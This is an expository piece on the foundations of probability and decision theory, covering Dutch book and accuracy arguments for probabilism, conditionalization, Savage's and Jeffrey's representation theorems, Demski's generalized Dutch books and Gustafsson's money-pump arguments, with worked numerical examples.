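*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses the same picture to construct the bets:

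1. Find the weighted average *c*\* nearest to the credences *c*. For (0.6, 0.6) it is (0.5, 0.5).
2. On each statement, bet a stake *S* equal to the credence minus the corresponding number in *c*\*. A negative stake means selling the ticket. In the rain case both stakes are 0.1, so the bets on rain and no rain are equal.
3. Work out the result in each world. A ticket with stake *S* costs *S* times the credence and pays *S* if the statement is true. If it rains, the agent gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.02. If it does not rain, the two terms change places and the total is the same. With $1 stakes, this is the loss of 20 cents.

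The recipe works in general because *c*\* is the nearest point. Consider the flat boundary through *c*\* at right angles to the line from *c* to *c*\*. Every world lies on this boundary or on the far side from *c*, since otherwise some weighted average of worlds would be nearer to *c* than *c*\* is. At prices *c*\* the bets would therefore make no profit in any world. At the agent's actual prices they cost more by the squared distance between *c* and *c*\*, so the agent loses at least that much in every world. For rain, this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

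The converse theorem is that an agent with probabilistically coherent credences faces no Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. If the credences are a weighted average of the worlds' truth values, then the agent's net results, averaged over the worlds with the same weights, come to zero. Numbers with a weighted average of zero cannot all be negative, so the agent does not lose in at least one world. Without this result the Dutch book argument would be weak, because obeying the axioms might not protect the agent from a sure loss.

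Obeying the axioms protects an agent from sets of bets that lose in every world, but not from bets that can lose and cannot win. For example, someone who is certain of rain will pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and can then only break even or lose. The theorem also applies only to finitely many bets placed at one time.

That restriction to finitely many bets excludes a troublesome case. Suppose somebody will pick a natural number, and an agent considers every number equally likely. It must give each a credence of 0, since any positive credence, repeated often enough, would add up to more than 1. These credences can satisfy all three axioms. But the agent will give away a ticket on every number for nothing, and one of those tickets is certain to win, so the agent is sure to lose money. Some philosophers conclude that credences must also be countably additive,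 meaning that additivity must hold for infinite lists of incompatible statements. De Finetti and Savage both refused to require this, and it seems harsh to forbid an agent to treat all the numbers alike. But if a sure loss merely illustrates a fault in the agent's credences, it doesn't matter that nobody could place infinitely many bets, and anyone who agrees with de Finetti has to explain why a sure loss reveals a fault only when the number of bets is finite.

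### What a sure loss shows

Even if an agent meets a bookmaker who knows its credences, the bets may favor the agent. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that for anyone whose credences violate the axioms, there is also a set of bets they would accept that guarantees them a profit. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is also willing to *sell* both tickets, collecting $1.20 and paying out $1. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

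Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then also sell both tickets at 60 cents, because each sale is favourable, and will make the same 20 cents. Under this assumption, every agent accepts some bets that guarantee a gain, but only an agent that violates the axioms accepts a finite set of bets that guarantees a loss. This restores the asymmetry, but it does not show that being open to a guaranteed loss is irrational for someone who has good reason to expect only generous bookmakers.

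Defenders who treat the loss only as a symptom avoid this problem, but they have to say what the underlying fault is. The philosopher Brad Armendt describes it as a divided mind, in which the agent gives conflicting evaluations of the same option. This describes the rain case well, but it is a poor description of someone who is slightly unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem because they have not heard about the proof. Their single credence in the theorem violates normalization, even though they need not have evaluated anything twice.

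David Christensen tried to make the argument without any connection to action. He imagined "simple agents" who value only money and value every dollar equally, and argued that credences sanctioning a losing set of bets as fair are defective in such agents, and therefore in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect belongs to the credences and preferences in combination, since the same credences might do no harm with other preferences. It concludes that the argument establishes a defect in how the agent evaluates options, given idealising assumptions about the link between credences and bets. It doubts that a person is irrational, all things considered, if the defect comes from failing to grasp some complicated logical truth.

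### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued, without appealing to bets, that credences that violate the axioms are needlessly inaccurate. Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, calls this approach the best and most popular argument for probabilism. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the sum of the squared distances between credences and their ideal values. The ideal credence is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

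With credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the total if it rains is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52,

and it is also 0.52 if it does not rain. Credences of one half each have a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The original credences are therefore dominated, since the alternative is more accurate whatever the weather. The remaining premise is that it is irrational to have credences that are dominated in this sense.

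The geometry is the same as for the bets. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line brings the credences closer to both ends of the line. The improvement of 0.02 is again the squared distance between the two points. According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), exactly the same credences satisfy the betting criterion and the penalty criterion.

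Predd and colleagues proved the result for a much wider class of penalties. They also give an example in which one event includes another. Let E be that it rains before noon and F that it rains at some time during the day. One forecaster gives E a probability of 0.6 and F a probability of 0.9. Another gives E 0.95 and F only 0.55, which violates the axioms because E cannot happen without F. The second forecaster's penalty is higher in every possible case:

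| What happens | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain before noon | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Rain only later | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain | 1.17 | 1.205 |

Their theorem holds for every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A rule is proper if an agent with credence *p* in a statement minimises its expected penalty only by reporting *p*. Under squared error, which is proper, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. The theorem shows that if credences violate the axioms, some credences that satisfy them have a lower penalty in every world. If credences satisfy the axioms, any different credences have a higher penalty in at least one world.

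The accuracy argument depends on the restriction to proper rules. If the penalty were the distance from the ideal, without squaring, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains. For any pair of credences, the penalties in the two cases would add up to 2, so no pair could score below 1 in both, and nothing would dominate the original pair. The usual objection to this rule is that it rewards exaggeration, since someone with a credence of 0.6 would expect to do best by reporting 1. But that expectation is calculated with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which already add up to 1. A critic can therefore say that the accuracy argument, like the betting argument, assumes part of its conclusion.

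The argument also gives little guidance on what to believe instead. It shows that something is wrong with 0.6 and 0.6, but the evidence has to determine the correction. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 60%. The sensible correction is then to keep 0.6 for rain and lower the credence in no rain to 0.4. These credences score 0.32 if it rains but 0.72 if it does not, so they do not dominate the original pair. Among pairs that add up to 1, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 dominate it.

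Dethier's own objection is that the proof requires every world to obey classical logic, and fails if the set includes even one world where a contradiction is true. Excluding such worlds because they are impossible would also exclude, on a common philosophical view, worlds where water is not H₂O. It would then have been irrational to be unsure of the chemistry before anyone did the experiments. Dethier concludes that a concern for truth alone cannot justify excluding only the worlds that violate logic, and that the argument also needs some account of evidence.

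### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that involves neither bets nor penalties. He assumed that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Together with some further conditions, including that logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, these assumptions imply that the plausibilities can be rescaled to obey the probability axioms.

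Several of these assumptions are controversial. If every statement gets a single number, the agent can compare any two statements, which is as doubtful as the completeness axiom for preferences. Cox also had to assume that the functions connecting the plausibilities are smooth. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a counterexample to the theorem that uses finitely many possibilities. Rigorous versions of the theorem typically avoid it by assuming a very rich stock of statements. An agent that is uncertain about logic fails the condition on equivalent statements.

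The rescaling also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Suppose someone raises each probability to the power 0.737 before reporting it. If rain and no rain each have probability one half, they report about 0.6 for both. These numbers satisfy Cox's conditions, since undoing the power gives probabilities again. Cox's theorem therefore does not rule them out, but a bookmaker who could treat them as prices would still make a profit.

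### Learning from evidence

Conditionalization is the Bayesian rule that when someone learns E, their new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E, which is *c*(H and E) divided by *c*(E). Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that this evening's forecast will predict rain, and 0.4 that it will predict rain and rain will follow. Their credence in rain given that forecast is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so if they hear it, their new credence in rain should be 0.8.

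The arguments above do not support this rule. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with pointing this out first, in 1967. If the person hears the forecast and adopts credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the new credences satisfy the axioms, so by the converse theorem no set of bets at the new prices guarantees a loss. The old credences also satisfied the axioms. Only the change from the old credences to the new ones breaks the rule, and the arguments above apply only to credences held at a single moment.

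David Lewis found a betting argument that can, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973. The bookmaker places some bets before the evidence arrives and another afterwards. Suppose the person plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 in rain if the forecast predicts it. The bookmaker begins by selling them three tickets, each at a price that their present credences make fair:

| The ticket wins if | It pays | Price |
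|---|---|---|
| the forecast predicts rain and it rains | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| the forecast does not predict rain | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| the forecast predicts rain | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The tickets cost 90 cents altogether. If the forecast does not predict rain, the person receives 80 cents and has lost 10. If it does, they receive 20 cents from the third ticket, and the bookmaker offers to buy a $1 ticket on rain from them for 60 cents, a price they now consider fair. They must pay out on this ticket any dollar they win on the first. They have spent 90 cents and received 80, so they have again lost 10 cents, whether or not it rains.

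*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains this with the same geometry, replacing the worlds with the planned future credences. Present credences should be a weighted average of the planned ones. The person's planned credence in "the forecast predicts rain and it rains" is 0.6 if the forecast predicts rain and 0 otherwise. Each case has a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.3, but their present credence is 0.4.

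The argument assumes that the person has settled on the plan in advance and that the bookmaker knows it. As Bas van Fraassen observed, someone who has no plan and just ends up with 0.6 gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit beforehand. So the argument supports planning to conditionalize, but it does not show that a person who departs from the rule without a plan is irrational. The rule also cannot be applied in this form when the evidence had a prior credence of zero, because that would require dividing by zero.

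The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will be true. Brian Skyrms proved that conditionalization is then safe from bets of this kind, and Dmitri Gallow has shown that it may not be safe otherwise. Suppose a die has landed out of sight, and someone will learn either that the result is at most four or that it is at least three. Their credence in "three or four" is now 1/3, and conditionalizing on either will raise it to 1/2. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on "three or four" from them for 33 cents today and sell it back for 50 cents tomorrow, so the person loses 17 cents by following the rule.

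An accuracy argument also supports conditionalization. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, if the evidence forms a partition and the scoring rule is proper, planning to conditionalize minimises the expected penalty, calculated from the agent's present credences. If the penalty in the forecast example is the squared error of the credence in rain alone, then when the forecast predicts rain, the person expects a penalty of 0.16 from a credence of 0.8 and 0.20 from a credence of 0.6. This argument doesn't depend on a bookmaker, but it compares expected penalties, and a plan with a higher expected penalty may still do better in some worlds.

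Bets over time give a further reason to doubt that a sure loss shows irrationality. In William Talbott's example, a person who ate spaghetti last night has a credence of 0.99 that they did. They eat it about one night in ten, and they expect that in a year they will have forgotten this meal and have a credence of 0.1 in it. They will pay 99 cents now for a ticket worth $1 if they ate spaghetti and, if their memory fades as expected, sell it for 10 cents next year, losing 89 cents whatever they ate. Most people would say that their credence today is reasonable. A defender of Lewis's argument can reply that this person only predicts their later credence, whereas the person with the forecast has chosen theirs and so endorses two different prices for the same bet. That reply is plausible, but it again relies on the conflicting evaluations rather than on the loss, which proves little by itself.

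## Deriving probability and utility together

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given and derives utilities from them. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent prices bets by their expected value, and derives the rules of probability from that. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that each therefore relies on what the other is supposed to establish. Someone who doubts all of expected utility theory can accept both proofs and still reject their conclusions. Convincing this person would require deriving probabilities and utilities together, from premises that mention neither.

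### Savage's theory

Savage's solution was to start from preferences between acts. He explains the set-up with an omelette in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954). Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
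| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The columns of the table are states, which describe the parts of the world that the cook does not control. The entries are consequences, meaning anything the cook cares about that might happen to the cook. Each row is an act, which is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If the cook is not sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two. The table contains no probabilities.

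Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat was, so he concludes that he should buy it now. The formal version concerns two acts that have the same consequences whenever some event E does not occur. Replacing those shared consequences with different ones, again the same for both acts, must not change the agent's preference between the acts.

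This axiom makes beliefs behave like probabilities. Suppose an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone prefers a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is red to one that pays $1 if it is black. By Savage's definition, this person considers red more probable than black. Now suppose both tickets also pay $1 if the ball is white. The tickets still don't differ on white, so the person must still prefer the first one and therefore consider "red or white" more probable than "black or white", as a non-numerical version of the additivity axiom requires.

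To get numerical probabilities, Savage assumes that the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as one likes, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose an agent considers these equally probable, and thinks rain is more probable than getting one of 716 given sequences but less probable than getting one of 717. Its credence in rain is then within a thousandth of 0.7, and more tosses would narrow the range further. Once every event has a probability, each act becomes a lottery, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies the utilities.

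The other axioms are that preferences are complete and transitive, that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, that learning the state never changes its ranking of consequences, and that the size of a prize never changes which event it would rather stake the prize on. If an agent's preferences satisfy all of these, there is exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* that is unique up to its scale and zero point, such that the agent ranks every act *f* by

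Σ *P*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*. (A further axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Savage later learned, to his surprise, that the full set implies that utility has an upper and a lower bound.)

Many people break the sure-thing principle in the urn case that the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. They prefer red to black, but they also prefer "black or white", which has a known chance of two in three, to "red or white". No credences fit both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. Binmore (2017) suggests in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that suspicion may be partly responsible. He and his colleagues found very little of this pattern in an experiment designed to reassure people that nobody was manipulating the draw. Someone who suspects that the experimenter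 will rig the urn after seeing which ticket they choose is not necessarily irrational, because Savage's theory does not cover situations in which the colour of the ball depends on the person's choice.

### What the states and acts must be like

In Savage's theory, the states must be independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. Suppose the states are the possible lengths of the smoker's life. If the smoker would enjoy a life of any given length more with cigarettes than without, the sure-thing principle implies that they should carry on smoking. This reasoning fails because smoking affects how long they live. Savage would need different states, such as the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. To choose them, one must already know which facts the agent considers independent of its acts, and that is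 part of what the theory was meant to derive from preferences.

The value of a consequence must also be the same in every state. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. The condition fails if the consequences are sums of money, because money may be worth more to a sick person who has to pay for help, or less to one who can no longer enjoy it. The consequences must instead be described in more detail, including the support the person would get from friends, family and the state. Bradley observes that people can rarely do this.

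Describing consequences in more detail creates another difficulty, because Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences. Suppose a shopper is choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so one of the consequences has to be "lemonade in hot weather". One act then produces lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Nobody could perform this act, but the theorem requires the shopper to have preferences about it. More precise consequences create more of these impossible acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that one can get essentially Savage's result with only two acts whose consequence is the same in every state. That removes some of the strangest acts, but the remaining requirements are not much easier to meet.

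### Small worlds

In Savage's theory, taken literally, an agent makes a single decision in its life, when it chooses a complete plan that accounts for everything that might happen. Savage summed this up with the proverb "Look before you leap". He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to carry the principle to its extreme, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead isolate small worlds, which are simplified problems with relatively few states and consequences. A buyer choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a definite consequence, although its value will depend on holidays, illness and inflation. Savage admitted he could not give general criteria for choosing a small world.

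He did work out one way in which a small world can mislead. Suppose someone considers good and poor health equally likely next year, but an extra $1,000 would be worth twice as much to them in good health. In a small world where the only consequences are "$1,000" and "nothing", they would rather stake the money on good health. Their preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and his formula for the resulting probability of good health gives

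(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/3.

This number correctly predicts their choices in the small world, but their credence is 1/2. Savage called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. Pseudo-microcosms are a serious problem for inferring beliefs from preferences, because nothing within the small world reveals the error.

Binmore argues that modern Bayesians have forgotten that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if you can always consider the possibilities before you act, and large if you cannot consider some of them until they arise. Binmore explains the restriction by arguing that Savage's axioms require only consistency, which takes work to achieve. His character Alice starts with gut feelings. For each course that events might take, she asks what she would then believe. Her answers probably conflict, so she adjusts them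 until they are consistent, and only then does she have credences to which she can apply conditionalization. She can finish only if she can list the possibilities in advance, because an event she had never thought of may give her good reason to start again.

Savage's text is less restrictive than Binmore suggests. He called it ridiculous to plan a whole life in detail, but he kept that one grand decision as the ideal for judging small worlds. Binmore is right, though, that the axioms leave out the work of becoming consistent. Savage considered treating calculation as an act that itself takes time and effort, and suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

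Economists who study unforeseen events usually assume some larger set of states that includes everything the agent has overlooked. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, does not, because no agent could write such a set down. In his main example, from the story of Odysseus, sailors who know nothing of the Sirens think they are choosing between a direct route past an island, which gets them home early, and a detour, which gets them home late. Choosing the direct route satisfies every axiom in their model, but it kills them. Circe enlarges Odysseus's model step by step. She warns him of the danger, suggests blocking the sailors' ears with wax, and then proposes that the crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely.

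Hammond's agent draws a tree of possible decisions and events, and cuts off the branches that are too complicated to analyse. At each cut, it estimates the value that a full analysis would have given the missing branch. Chess programs evaluate positions in a similar way. The agent maximises expected value in the shortened tree, makes one decision, and then adds to the tree before making the next. Expected utility remains a rule for choosing within a model. However, the quality of the choice depends heavily on the estimates, and an agent can satisfy the axioms even when its estimates are very bad.

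### Beliefs and desires about the same things

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that needs neither impossible acts nor independent states. Jeffrey's agent has both beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it rains" or "I live to ninety". An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I quit smoking". The desirability of a proposition *p* is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given *p*:

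Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*)*P*(*pᵢ* | *p*),

where the *pᵢ* are mutually incompatible and together cover every way for *p* to be true.

Suppose the smoker gives a long life a desirability of 10 with cigarettes and 9 without, and a short life 4 with cigarettes and 3 without. If the probability of a long life is 0.5 given smoking and 0.8 given quitting, smoking has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and quitting has 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Quitting is better, and the smoker can describe the problem in the natural way. Causal decision theorists object to using these conditional probabilities because, if a gene caused both a taste for smoking and an early death, the formula might still favour quitting even though it would not lengthen anybody's life.

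The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in 1966. Its distinctive axiom is averaging. For any incompatible propositions *p* and *q*:

- if *p* ≻ *q*, then *p* ≻ (*p* or *q*) ≻ *q*;
- if *p* ∼ *q*, then *p* ∼ (*p* or *q*) ∼ *q*.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. This person must rank the prospect of visiting one or the other below certainly visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above certainly visiting the Getty.

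Bolker also assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent can divide every proposition into smaller ones indefinitely. A last axiom, impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose *p* and *q* are equally desirable, and *r* is more desirable and incompatible with both. An agent that is indifferent between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*" presumably considers *p* and *q* equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every suitable *r*. Jeffrey defended the axiom by saying that it "is there because we need it".

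Even if an agent satisfies all these axioms, its preferences usually fail to determine its credences. Here are two sets of probabilities and desirabilities for tomorrow's weather:

| Weather | Probability (Ann) | Desirability (Ann) | Probability (Ben) | Desirability (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Cloudy | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rainy | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Ann thinks sun and rain are equally probable, and Ben thinks sun is three times as probable as rain, but they rank every combination in the same order. For example, "sunny or cloudy" has a desirability of 0.5 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, so both rank it between "sunny" and "cloudy".

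The reason is that desirability is a ratio. Let *V*(*p*) be the probability of *p* multiplied by its desirability, with the scale set so that the certain proposition has a desirability of 0. Like probability, *V* adds up over incompatible propositions, and Des(*p*) = *V*(*p*)/*P*(*p*). Replacing *P* with *P* + *cV*, for some constant *c* (1/2 in the table), changes the desirability of *p* to Des(*p*)/(1 + *c*·Des(*p*)). This increases whenever the old desirability does, so the order stays the same. The only limit on *c* is that no probability may become negative. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, *c* must be 0 and the probabilities are unique.

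Savage's agent would also compare winning a dollar if it is sunny with winning a dollar if it rains, which would separate Ann from Ben. Jeffrey deliberately did not require preferences over artificial gambles, and leaving out these impossible acts means that preferences no longer determine unique probabilities. Economists who think that beliefs must show up in choices find this unacceptable. The philosopher James Joyce accepts it, and argues that reasonable conditions on preferences should not be expected to settle what someone believes. Anyone who wants unique probabilities can add axioms about which propositions the agent considers more probable. That seems the more honest course, but then some of the rules for belief no longer come from preferences.

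### Which axioms a loss can enforce

Demski sorts the axioms of these theories by the kind of support they have. Some are enforceable, meaning that a trader could make an agent that violates them lose money. Transitivity is the standard example, and he tentatively added averaging. Others merely seem right, and he put independence in this group, though he suspected that a suitable loss argument for it existed. The rest are structural, meaning that they mainly serve to make the proof work. He counts continuity, impartiality and endless divisibility as structural, along with completeness if rationality requires only that an agent *could* fill the gaps in its preferences. This matters because an agent with no reason to accept the structural axioms has no reason to accept the conclusion of a representation theorem that relies on them.

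In 2017 Demski tried to derive the whole theory from losses alone. His proof uses a game between an agent and a bookmaker. At every stage the agent holds a proposition (roughly, something that will be true), a sum of money, and some tickets that pay out if other propositions are true. The game goes as follows:

1. The bookmaker chooses what the agent holds at the start.
2. The bookmaker makes a series of offers. Each is a set of possible holdings that includes the current one, and the agent picks from it. If the agent is indifferent between several, the bookmaker decides.
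3. The bookmaker tests some propositions. Each test reveals whether a proposition is true, and the tickets on it pay out.

The agent regrets the result if it is no better than what the agent would have had after the same tests by keeping its original holding. If the agent has traded away its original proposition, the trade may have changed what is true, so the agent regrets the result only if it is no better than anything the original holding could have led to. A generalized Dutch book is a bookmaker's strategy that makes the agent regret every possible result and leaves it strictly worse off in at least one.

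A generalized Dutch book is broader than an ordinary one because it also covers bets that the agent can lose but cannot profit from, such as paying $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains. An agent that avoids generalized Dutch books must therefore assign a credence above 0 to every proposition it treats as possible.

Averaging shows how the proofs work. Suppose the museum-goer likes "one or the other" better than either museum. The bookmaker starts them with the museum they prefer and charges a small fee to swap it for "one or the other". A test then reveals which museum it is, and they have paid the fee for either the same museum or a worse one. If they like "one or the other" less than either museum, the bookmaker starts them with "one or the other" and charges a fee to swap it for the museum they like less. Without the swap, they would have visited a museum at least as good and kept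 their money.

Similar arguments establish transitivity, the probability axioms and Jeffrey's rule for desirability. An agent's credence in a proposition is defined here as the value it places on a $1 ticket. Conversely, if an agent's preferences follow Jeffrey's rule, and its probabilities obey the axioms and are never 0 for a possible proposition, it can value money and tickets in a way that leaves no generalized Dutch book. Demski does not need to assume continuity, impartiality or endless divisibility. Without these assumptions, the probabilities and utilities may include infinitesimals, and they are even further from unique than Bolker's. Zoltan Domotor had earlier found axioms that are both necessary and sufficient for a theory like Jeffrey's, but Demski thought the main one was little more than a restatement of the conclusion.

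The rules of the game assume completeness by requiring the agent to pick at least one option from every set. Demski defends this on the grounds that agents do have to choose, but that justifies completeness only if a preference is no more than a disposition to choose. The game also requires that, when an agent would accept either of two options, taking any amount of money away from one makes the agent choose the other. This holds for someone who finds the options equally good, but not for the raffle entrant who could not compare the tent ticket with a 0.35 chance of the bicycle, since a penny would not help them decide. The rules therefore exclude agents with incomplete preferences before the bookmaker makes any offer.

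Money has to meet several other conditions. More of it is always better, every strict preference is worth paying some small amount for, and a large enough sum outweighs any preference. The value of a ticket must also not depend on what else the agent owns, which is a version of the earlier premise about packages of bets. Demski proves that an agent with any preferences over propositions could value imaginary money in the required way, so these conditions do not restrict what it can prefer. He was still uneasy about them because it is unclear why an agent should revise its actual preferences after losing imaginary money.

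The game still requires the agent to be logically omniscient, because the bookmaker can test logical truths. Demski hoped to relax the argument later for agents with limited computing power. The agent's choice may depend only on the options in front of it, not on what it has already given up or what the bookmaker is likely to offer next, so it cannot protect itself by noticing a bad series of trades and stopping.

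## Money pumps and the four axioms

An agent that can foresee a series of trades, or that considers what it has already given up, is harder to exploit than the agent in Demski's game. How much harder depends on which VNM axioms its preferences violate.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) looks for a money pump against violations of each axiom. For a pump to count, the agent must know in advance every offer it will receive, since losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. The agent must also end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

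### Transitivity

Gustafsson begins with an example of a job offer in 1955. A university offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000, and the dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate values one step up in rank at more than $500, so they prefer full to associate and associate to assistant. But they would rather have the extra $1,000 than go up two ranks, so they prefer assistant to full. The candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe each time to trade full for assistant, then assistant for associate, then associate for full. They end up with the original contract and $60 less.

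A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by reasoning backwards. At the third offer they would pay to swap associate for full, so accepting the second offer leads to the full professorship at a total cost of $60. They prefer the assistant professorship at a cost of $20, so they refuse the second offer. They have then paid only one bribe, for a contract they like better than the original.

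The dean can defeat this foresight by changing the offers. The candidate again starts with the full professorship, and the negotiation ends as soon as they accept something:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

The candidate would accept the third offer, because they prefer assistant to full. At the second offer they would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. So at the first offer they are choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship. If they prefer full to associate by more than $20, they pay. They could have kept the contract without paying by refusing all three offers, but they can foresee that they would not refuse all three.

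Some philosophers think cyclic preferences can be reasonable. In the spirit of Larry Temkin's work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty. This explains how a cycle might arise, but the buyer would still pay to trade around it.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments imply that even preferring more money is irrational. Suppose a trader offers a dollar, then another, and so on without end, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a fee. Someone who prefers more money seems bound to accept each dollar and so end up poorer. Gustafsson replies that someone who was going to accept every offer would foresee the loss and refuse the first. But wherever they stop, they miss a dollar they could have had. Missing a sure gain cannot by itself show that preferences are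 irrational, so the test counts only cases where the agent pays for something they could have kept.

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle of strict preference. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If they care only about taste, they are indifferent within the first two pairs. Small charges turn these preferences into a cycle:

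- Three lumps for 2 cents is better than one lump for free, if they care enough about the taste.
- Two lumps for 1 cent is better than three lumps for 2 cents, because they taste the same.
- One lump for free is better than two lumps for 1 cent, for the same reason.

The dean's second scheme then works on them too. The argument assumes that any charge, however small, breaks a tie, which is not always true. Someone with no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still have none if Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson treats such a person's preferences as effectively incomplete, and relies on a separate argument against incomplete preferences. The case for full transitivity is therefore no stronger than the case for completeness, although the case against strict cycles does not depend on completeness.

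### Independence and the Allais choices

Suppose someone prefers B to A, but prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. They hold a ticket for the B-or-C toss and pay a penny to exchange it for a ticket for the A-or-C toss. If the coin gives them A, they pay another penny to swap it for B. They end up with what their original ticket would have given them, but they are one penny poorer if the coin gave them C and two pennies poorer if it gave them A.

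Foresight prevents this too, because someone who knows they will swap A for B can see that the first penny buys nothing. Gustafsson therefore starts them with the A-or-C ticket, and the trader asks for a penny to go away. If they refuse and the coin gives them A, the trader will offer B in exchange, and they will accept. Refusing to pay therefore leaves them, in effect, with the B-or-C ticket, which they like less than the A-or-C ticket minus a penny. So they pay, although they could have kept their ticket for free by turning down both offers.

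The best-known violations of independence come from Allais's two choices, one between the lotteries Safe 1 and Risky 1 below, and the other between Safe 2 and Risky 2.

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Risky 1 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Safe 2 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Risky 2 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose Safe 1 and Risky 2. No utility function fits both choices. Safe 1 has the higher expected utility only if

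0.11 *u*($1 million) > 0.10 *u*($5 million) + 0.01 *u*(nothing),

and Risky 2 has the higher expected utility only if the opposite inequality holds. The first pair differs from the second only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

Gustafsson also has a money pump for these preferences. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether someone receives Safe 2 or Risky 1. After the toss, they would pay $10 to swap Safe 2 for Risky 2, or Risky 1 for Safe 1. Before the toss, they have a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and the two swaps together leave these chances unchanged. The person can therefore foresee paying $10 for no improvement, so they will pay $5 to cancel the swaps, which leaves them $5 poorer with the same prospects they started with. The same method works against people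 who make Ellsberg's choices about the urn.

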